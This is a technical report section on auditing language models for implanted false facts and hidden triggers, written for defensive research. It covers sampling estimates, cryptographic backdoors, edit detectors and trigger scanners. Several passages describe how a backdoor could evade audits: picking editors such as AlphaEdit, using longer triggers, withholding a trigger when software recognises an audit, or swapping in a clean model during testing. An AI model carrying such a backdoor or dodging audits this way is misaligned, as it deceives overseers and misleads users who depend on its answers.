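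Combining the lists adds limited coverage because they tend to miss the same facts. A subject too obscure for Wikidata is also likely to be missing from the logs and from a list generated by a language model. Four lists that each covered 30% of the implanted facts would together cover 76% if they were independent, but lists of facts rarely are.

### Estimating what the catalogue leaves out

Statisticians have two well-known ways to estimate how much a sample has missed. The first is the Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next draw will be something not yet in the sample.

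Suppose a language model writes 1,000 questions, with many repeats. They cover 640 different facts:

- 450 facts come up once.
- 120 facts come up twice.
- 70 facts come up more often, and account for the other 310 questions.

The estimate is the number of facts that came up exactly once, divided by the number of questions. Here it is 450/1,000, so the next question has about a 45% chance of concerning a new fact. This works because if we remove one of the 1,000 questions at random, there is a 45% chance that none of the other 999 concerns the same fact, and the 1,001st question should concern a new fact about as often.

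The estimate can be far off when the sample is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the true missing mass after 1,000 independent draws is within 16 percentage points of the estimate. The margin falls to five points after 10,000 draws. The same guarantee requires about 26 million draws to narrow the margin to 0.1 points, which is the share of corrupted facts in the running example.

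In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the estimator to software testing, treating reports from test users as the draws. They call the result a conservative upper bound, but the bound holds only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true missing mass averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples. An auditor who needs a bound for a single audit should add a margin for error.

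Their approach suits logs of users' questions. If 4,000 facts come up exactly once in a log of 100,000 questions, about 4% of future questions will concern facts that aren't in the log, as long as people keep asking the same kinds of question. A hospital would want this figure because it measures how often its staff will depend on answers nobody has checked.

The second method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist marks and releases one catch, then checks what share of a second catch is marked. Two catalogues can serve as the two catches. Suppose one lists 2,000 facts, the other lists 1,500, and 600 are in both. The first catalogue contains 40% of the second one's facts, so it presumably contains about 40% of all the facts. The estimated total is 2,000/0.4, or 5,000. Together the two catalogues list 2,900, which leaves about 2,100 that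 neither has.

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) reports ten runs of a small version of the GPTKB method on ancient Babylon, using GPT-4.1-mini with the same settings each time. Each run produced about 1,670 entities. On average, 33% of the entities found by either of two runs were found by both, or about 830 entities. Applying capture–recapture to these figures gives a total of about 3,360, so each run covered roughly half.

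That total could be too high or too low. One run might list "Marduk Temple" and another "Temple of Marduk", and counting these as different entities makes the total too high. When Giordano and Razniewski counted near-identical meanings as matches, an average of 58.3% of one run's entities had a match in the other, which would lower the total to about 2,860. But every run is also more likely to list well-known entities. The overlap was 51% for the best-known quarter of those in Wikidata and 22% for entities that Wikidata lacks. This shared bias makes the lists overlap more than independent lists would, so the estimated total comes out too low.

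With some models there may be no total to estimate. Llama 4 Scout had listed about 440,000 Babylonian entities after 96 hours and was still producing new ones. Most of what it generated was invented.

### Residual risk in software testing

Security researchers have used these estimates for years. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of partly random inputs to another program to try to make it crash. If it finds no crash in a week, the researcher still doesn't know whether a bug remains, just as an auditor doesn't know after a clean audit whether a false fact remains. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed treating the search like a survey of insects in a rainforest, where each path an input takes through the program's code counts as a species.

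His example is a week-long test of libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 7 in a million. After 24 hours, with 95 such paths in 124.8 million inputs, it was 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the program. A crash would count as a new species, so Böhme treats this chance as an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes a vulnerability, which he calls the residual risk. He also reports a related estimate of the total number of paths, by which the fuzzer had found 78% of them after 12 hours and 98% after 24. A researcher can reasonably use such estimates to decide when to stop.

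Böhme adds in a footnote that every such claim holds only for inputs the fuzzer could generate. For security, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), this means the residual risk is the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better fuzzer than the tester finds a vulnerability the tester missed.

An attacker who implants false facts doesn't meet that condition, because he creates the weakness himself rather than searching for it with the auditor's tools. If two models differ only in one implanted fact, and the question generator would never ask about it, the auditor gets the same questions and answers from both models. Any estimate based on them must then also be the same. The missing mass could be almost zero for both models. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) develops alternatives to Good–Turing meant to be more accurate,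 but they have the same limitation because they work only from the sample.

Uniform sampling avoided this problem because every fact in the catalogue had the same chance of selection, whichever facts the attacker chose. A question generator is more likely to select some facts than others, and the attacker can pick facts that it is very unlikely to select.

A more relevant test would measure how many of the facts an attacker might choose are in the catalogue. The auditor could ask a few colleagues who haven't seen the catalogue to think like attackers and name 30 facts they would corrupt, then count how many are in it. If all 30 are, the auditor can be 95% confident that the catalogue covers at least 90.5% of the facts such people would choose, by the same bound as for 30 clean probes. The result still depends on how closely the colleagues resemble the real attacker, but the test does measure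 the c in the formula.

### Falsehoods that appear only under a trigger

A model may also answer a listed question correctly in one context and falsely in another. If a trigger brings out the false answer, the auditor has to ask the right question in the right context, so the catalogue becomes a list of question-context pairs. With 10,000 facts and 1,000 possible contexts, there are 10 million pairs. If ten facts are each false in one context, only ten of those pairs produce a false answer, and the auditor needs about 2.6 million probes.

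At $0.0004 each, that would cost about $1,000, so an auditor may be able to find a trigger that comes from a short list of contexts, such as the languages the model speaks, the professions of its users or the months of the year. If the trigger is three arbitrary words, a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion possible phrases, and the same calculation gives a cost of about $130 trillion.

Candidate triggers are easier to pool than facts. If a single trigger word works wherever it appears in a prompt, an auditor can put 1,000 words in front of a question and test them all at once. Fifty prompts would cover the whole vocabulary for that question. The attacker can prevent this by using a longer phrase, or by training the model to ignore the trigger in a jumble of words. (Recovering a trigger from the weights is a different approach, which doesn't require guessing.)

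A trigger that is rare in the audit can be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include few snowy roads, but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. In the hospital's case, the trigger could be the hospital's name, which its software puts in the system prompt for every conversation. An auditor who tests the model without that prompt would never see the falsehood, but every nurse would. The simple remedy is to audit the model with the hospital's actual system prompt.

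### Triggers that no auditor can find

Cryptography makes it possible to build triggers that no feasible amount of questioning will find. Srivastava proves this using trapdoor one-way functions. Anyone who knows such a function can compute it quickly, but only someone with a secret, called the trapdoor, can reverse it. Each input to the model has two parts, x and π, and the model behaves safely unless applying its hidden function to π gives exactly x.

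For an auditor who picks both parts at random, this happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of each part in bits. At 128 bits, that is about one in 3 × 10³⁸. But an accomplice who has the trapdoor and controls the model's inputs in everyday use can calculate a matching π for any x. The model can therefore misbehave every time someone uses it without ever doing so in an audit. This result covers any number of questions that an auditor could feasibly ask, whereas the limit on adaptive questioning tells us little about large audits.

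The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Trapdoor one-way functions exist. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The auditor sees only the model's answers and has realistic computing power.
- The model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent.
- The auditor can't compute the hidden function. Otherwise, the auditor could choose any π, calculate the matching x and set off the trigger at once.

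The last assumption is doubtful for a model that anyone can download, because the function is somewhere in the weights. An auditor who managed to extract it could break the scheme.

An attacker who is worried only about questioning could just use a random 128-bit password. It would be just as impossible to guess, and its security would not depend on an unproved assumption. But anyone who saw the password once could use it with any question, whereas a matching π works only for its own x.

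*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that trains a model for a client, such as a bank that pays for a program to approve or refuse loans. The company returns a program that seems accurate but contains a backdoor. Anyone with the secret key can get an application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

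They prove two main results. The first uses digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Only inputs that carry a valid signature trigger the backdoor, and nobody can forge a signature without the key. Even an auditor who can query both the original model and the altered one can't feasibly find a single input on which they differ. A reference model, which is very useful against ordinary implanted facts, therefore doesn't help here if the auditor can only query the models. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor.

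In the second result, the auditor can also read all the weights and the training data, and still can't tell whether there is a backdoor. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a random network with a single hidden layer. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in data are hard to solve. No comparable result exists for a large language model. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by poisoning the training data would probably not be undetectable in this strong sense.

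Very little of this applies to ordinary implanted facts if the attacker wants to mislead ordinary users. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of acetaminophen won't include a digital signature in the question. To mislead the nurse, the model must give the false answer to a plain question, which an auditor can also ask. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point mathematically, showing that a backdoor can be undetectable only if the inputs that trigger it are vanishingly rare in the client's own data.

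The theorems do apply if the attacker also controls what reaches the model, for example by supplying the hospital's software. The software could attach a valid π to every question, and an audit of the model alone would find nothing. The auditor should therefore test the complete system the hospital will use. Even this test fails if the software can recognise an audit and leave out the π.

### The choice of questions matters most

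An experiment supports the view that choosing the right questions matters more than asking many. *Trust from afar*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests how many questions it takes to tell an altered version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from a trusted reference copy. The altered versions included fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored models, and one that switched between models depending on the question.

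Detecting a change depended mainly on the kind of question and much less on the kind of change. The switching model passed a test of repeated tokens but failed the first mixed set of questions. A backdoored model passed every ordinary kind of test, but one question exposed it when the questions were designed to account for the trigger.

This last result fits the arithmetic. The hit rate ε was close to zero for ordinary questions and close to one for questions aimed at the trigger, so the number of probes fell from impractically many to one. The result offers an auditor only limited encouragement, because someone has to know something about the trigger to write such questions. GPT-2 is also far smaller than the models hospitals would use today.

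*Trust from afar* also points out that no statistical test can rule out a provider who switches to a clean model during the audit. It proposes that the provider commit to one model and attach to each answer a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. The proofs would make the audit results apply to later answers, though they wouldn't show that the model is free of implanted facts.

### Auditing a declared domain

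An auditor who can't list every fact that matters can make a narrower claim about facts that someone has already listed. For example, suppose a hospital's formulary, the list of drugs it has approved for use, contains 500 drugs, and the pharmacists choose 20 facts about each, such as the maximum dose, the interval between doses and the adjustment for kidney disease. That makes 10,000 questions, as in the running example, but this time coverage is complete because the claim is only about those questions.

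The auditor also doesn't need to sample, because asking all 10,000 questions costs about $4. If the pharmacists want every pair of drugs checked for dangerous interactions too, that takes another 124,750 questions and about $50. A full check catches even a single implanted fact, provided that the probe reveals it. At the earlier sensitivity of 0.6, catching it with 95% confidence would take four independent passes. The answer key is normally the expensive part, but it should already exist in the hospital's drug references.

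Natural errors also become useful findings, because a hospital wants to fix a wrong dose whether or not someone implanted it. Every confirmed error within the domain is a good reason to correct or reject the model.

If the hospital's software lets staff ask about anything, they will soon ask about drugs that aren't in the formulary, which the audit didn't cover. The software could refuse such questions or mark the answers as unchecked. It could also insert the drug's name into a fixed question, so that the model receives exactly the wording used in the audit. The prompt then couldn't contain an attacker's trigger unless the attacker controlled the software.

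A hospital with fixed questions and a complete answer key doesn't need a language model for plain questions about doses, and looking up the answers would be safer. A model is useful for tasks a table can't do, such as reading a patient's notes and flagging that the usual dose is too high. But those notes are free text, which may contain a trigger, and nobody can list all the notes that patients will ever have. The hospital can still reduce the risk by having the model read the notes and letting the software take every dose from the table.

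## Can inspecting the model replace asking about each fact?

An auditor who has a model's weights can inspect the model as well as question it. Some inspection methods examine how the model handles a particular question. They can make each probe more informative, but someone still has to list the facts to check. Other methods start from the weights alone and could in principle find a false fact that nobody had listed.

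### Spotting an edited fact by its overconfidence

After a locate-and-edit method implants a false answer, the model tends to give it a much higher probability than it gave the true one. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, the original answers had an average probability of 0.045, and the false answers that ROME put in their place averaged 0.87.

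*Has this Fact been Edited?* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a simple classifier on such traces. The researchers changed facts in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, then asked about each fact in different words from the edit. For every question, they recorded the hidden state (the numbers the model computes internally) at the last token and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. The classifier learned to separate edited from unedited facts using 63 examples of each. It doesn't need the true answers.

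The tests covered two locate-and-edit methods, ROME and MEMIT, and two methods that train a second neural network to work out the weight changes, MEND and MALMEN. The table gives the results for false facts in GPT-J. The rates for unedited facts assume that half of the test facts were edited, and the last two columns apply both rates to the full catalogue of the running example:

| Editing method | Edited facts flagged | Unedited facts flagged | Implanted facts found, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 9,990 |
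|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90% | 9% | 9 | 870 |
| MEMIT | 77% | 20% | 8 | 2,040 |
| MEND | 59% | 39% | 6 | 3,930 |
| MALMEN | 62% | 38% | 6 | 3,800 |

On a second set of facts, the ROME classifier wrongly flagged only 1.4% of unedited facts, which would still mean about 140 false alarms.

The classifier is more useful in combination with an answer key. Suppose the model naturally gets 20% of the catalogue wrong. An auditor who ran the classifier only on the wrong answers would be left with nine implanted facts and about 175 false alarms, at the ROME rates in the table. The answer key alone would leave ten implanted facts among 2,000 natural errors. (This assumes that the classifier treats natural errors like any other unedited fact.)

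An auditor normally has no known edits in the suspect model to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the classifier on edits they had made in an original model and tested it on edits in a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, the F1 score, which combines the share of edits caught with the share of alarms that are real, was 95%, compared with 96.6% when the classifier was trained and tested on the same model. When the test facts also came from a different dataset, F1 was 83% to 91% for ROME, 70% to 77% for MEMIT and 7% to 64% for MALMEN. The auditor also has to know which editing method the attacker used, and the researchers left detecting falsehoods implanted by fine-tuning to later work.

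### Activation classifiers and fine-tuned falsehoods

Slocum and colleagues tested classifiers on falsehoods implanted by fine-tuning, starting with a general truth detector, an activation classifier trained on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. It was no use for detecting the implanted falsehoods because it classified most of them as true and the original facts as false. The main exceptions were the most egregious falsehoods.

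They then built a classifier to detect implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They included the true implants to keep the classifier from just learning which statements came from synthetic documents. They trained it on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. It flagged most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed every one about events after the model's training data ends, and three of the five about plausible earlier events. A slightly wrong drug dose is probably more like the falsehoods it missed than like the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

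The classifier also learned from 19 other falsehoods in the same model, all correctly labelled, and an auditor would not have such examples. An auditor could implant practice falsehoods in a copy of the model, but the experiment doesn't show whether a classifier trained on them would detect falsehoods that someone else had implanted. The classifier may also have learned some incidental patterns. One feature it used responded to how "normal" a text was, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that this feature picked up the surprised tone of the synthetic documents.

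A good classifier raises the sensitivity s in the sampling formula. Raising s from 0.6 to 0.9 would cut the running example's 4,315 probes to about 2,880. Even a perfect classifier would need 2,588 probes, and it would never be given a falsehood outside the catalogue to check.

### Reading the false answer from the weights

ROME implants a fact by adding a simple update to one large matrix of weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that this matrix alone can be enough to recover the false answer. They made 600 copies of the matrix, each with a different known edit, and put them into the model one at a time. The prompt was always the same five meaningless tokens. They trained other weights in the same layer until the model responded with the false answer from each edit. The model could then usually give the false answer for edits it had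 never seen. For example, if someone had changed "vaccines contain antigens" to "vaccines contain microchips", the model would output "microchips".

How well this works depends on the editing method:

| Editing method | Models tested | False answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 4 | 91% to 99% |
| MEND | 2 | over 99% |
| MEMIT | 2 | 66% and 91% |
| AlphaEdit | 2 | 2% and 3% |

Youssef and colleagues think AlphaEdit escapes detection because it doesn't make the false answer as dominant as other editors do. The detection method therefore works best against edits that make the false answer more dominant than necessary, and an attacker can avoid it by choosing a newer editor such as AlphaEdit.

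The auditor needs the suspect model's weights and has to know which matrix to examine. Although the method doesn't use the original version of that matrix, Youssef and colleagues made their 600 practice edits in the original model, so the method as they ran it doesn't suit a model of unknown origin. An auditor who had the original model could subtract its matrix from the suspect one instead.

Tracing recovers the false answer but not the whole fact. A separate classifier picked the correct type of edited relation from 30 options in 65% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3. Neither method identifies the subject, but knowing the answer could still shorten a search considerably. An auditor who learned that the false answer was "6 grams" could ask for the maximum doses of the 500 drugs in the hospital's formulary and skip the other 9,500 questions. The tests covered one edit at a time, so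 it isn't clear what tracing would recover from a matrix with ten edits.

### Undoing an edit without knowing what it was

An auditor can also try to remove any edits and see what changes. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces that can be ranked by size, and a crude edit tends to be among the largest. Youssef and colleagues found that removing up to 15 of the largest pieces restored the original answer for 94% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. Edits made with AlphaEdit were harder to undo. Removing 475 pieces from each affected matrix reversed 81% of them in GPT-2 XL, and removing 2,162 reversed 64% in Llama 3.

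Holmov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, Llama-3.2 and Qwen2.5, edits made with ROME and MEMIT depend on a shared set of weights, whatever the fact. They trained a single mask, which sets chosen entries of the edited matrix to zero, on 3,000 edits. The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in one layer, depending on the model and method. It made the model prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of edits not used in training.

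Holmov and colleagues think the edit leaves the true fact in the model but produces an exaggerated signal. Later layers rely too heavily on this signal, which overrides the original answer. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which is good evidence that the edits need the masked weights. This may also explain why classifiers can recognise edited facts. The study didn't cover AlphaEdit, MEND or MALMEN.

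Neither technique identifies the false fact, but an auditor without a reference model could use the treated copy as a rough substitute. The auditor would then need the catalogue again to compare the two copies, and some of the differences would be side effects of the treatment. For example, the mask for MEMIT edits made Llama-3.2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

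A result from Youssef and colleagues suggests a test for tampering that doesn't require questions about facts. They had models continue 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages while they removed between zero and 15 pieces from one matrix. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage when the matrix was unedited and 2.46 when ROME had edited it. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, at 1.36 against 1.84. These averages don't show how often the test would be wrong about a single model.

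All of this work concerns methods that edit a few matrices. It doesn't cover synthetic document fine-tuning, which produces the most durable falsehoods.

### Scanning for triggers

Some scanners look for backdoors without knowing the trigger or what it does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, rely on the fact that models memorise parts of their training data, and that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

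1. It gives the model only the special marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The output often includes whole poisoned examples, trigger and all.
2. It looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores their effect. A trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
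4. It tries the ten best candidates on further questions and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence when they saw a trigger, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though by the bound for zero events, its false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Finding part of a trigger was often enough. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. An attacker could use extra training to make partial triggers work less often.

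Microsoft, which developed the scanner, says that it requires the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and should be only one part of a broader defence. Most implanted false facts have no trigger, so the last two steps would find nothing. The first step might still be useful. A model trained on 40,000 documents about one falsehood could leak fragments of them, which the auditor could use to decide what to ask about. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this.

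A much larger trial suggests caution about trigger searches in general. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed an auditor who has the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no reference model or training data. Three methods that use the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the real one, only generic strings that make a model misbehave whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

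Trying candidates one by one worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. This takes about 3.6 million prompts per model, which would cost about $1,440 at the price used earlier. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the real trigger in the list and tested it in the position used in training, and a real auditor couldn't be sure of doing either.

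False alarms were also a problem. In one model that was supposed to label dangerous requests as unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe", so the real trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the false candidates by measuring how strongly each token suppresses the link between the prompt and the weights behind the normal behaviour.

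The attack most like an implanted false fact had no trigger token. The researchers trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up and to behave normally otherwise. They note that no search over tokens can reveal this to an auditor who doesn't already suspect who the target is. The auditor would need a list of people to check, rather than a list of facts.

### Comparing whole models

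Comparing the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted copy is the nearest real equivalent to a single pooled test of every fact. The comparison can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one bit of the file changes. If the two hashes match, the weights are identical, and so are all the facts stored in them, including any outside the catalogue of 10,000.

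If two copies of a model have matching weights, both could still contain the same falsehoods. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either, because compressing the model or retraining it honestly also changes the weights. When the weights differ, an auditor who has both sets can subtract one from the other. A single ROME edit would be easy to spot because it changes only one matrix, and every row of the difference is a multiple of the same row. Changes spread across the whole model would be much harder to interpret.

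Customers of a hosted model can't hash its weights, but they can test whether its behaviour has changed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, where a model chooses its most likely token, such a prompt sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, after which the model always gives the same token. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to small changes grows without limit for tied prompts and vanishes for all others.

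Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial models they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The customer records the answers to these prompts, repeats the prompts later, and concludes that the model has changed if a token appears in one set of answers and not in the other. If two tokens are perfectly tied and the customer takes ten samples each time, the probability of wrongly flagging an unchanged model is at most 0.4%. Chauvin and colleagues ran the method on 93 commercial endpoints. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only answers, but works less well for reasoning models, where border inputs are harder to find.

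The random prompts have nothing to do with the facts in the catalogue, so the result can't show whether a fact has changed. New hardware, a different system prompt or a compressed version of the model could all break a tie. The customer also needs answers recorded before the attack. Ten careful edits might not show up at all. AlphaEdit, in particular, limits its changes to avoid disturbing the model's other knowledge, so it might leave many ties intact.

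### What access is worth

Companies are often reluctant to give auditors access to a model's internals, so it matters whether more data or computing power can make up for it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied all three for three kinds of audit. In the one closest to this subject, an auditor trains a detector to recognise when a language model is lying. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect:

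| What the detector can use | 100 training transcripts | 3,000 training transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore improved detection slightly more than thirty times as much data did. Each further layer added at most 0.01, and making the detector 25 times larger added at most 0.035. For three of the four language models, an auditor negotiating for limited access would do well to request one layer and many transcripts. The fourth, Mistral, also benefited from deeper layers, but more data could make up for not having them.

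The trade-off between queries and access to internals was very different in the other audits. One audit estimated how differently a small classifier treats two groups of people. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the auditor's own model was reasonably large, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the estimate is of a difference between averages of the outputs. In the remaining audit, a developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had.

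These figures don't show how much inspection would help with implanted facts, and there is reason to expect it to help less. A reply counted as a lie in the training data only if the model answered the same question correctly when not told to deceive. A model with a thoroughly implanted falsehood may have no correct answer to contrast with the false one, which is probably why the general truth detector failed on such models. The lie detectors also transferred badly to other kinds of lies. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they were trained on and 0.67 on others, and more training data often lowered the second figure. An auditor who trains a classifier on practice implants could see a similar drop if the attacker used a different method.
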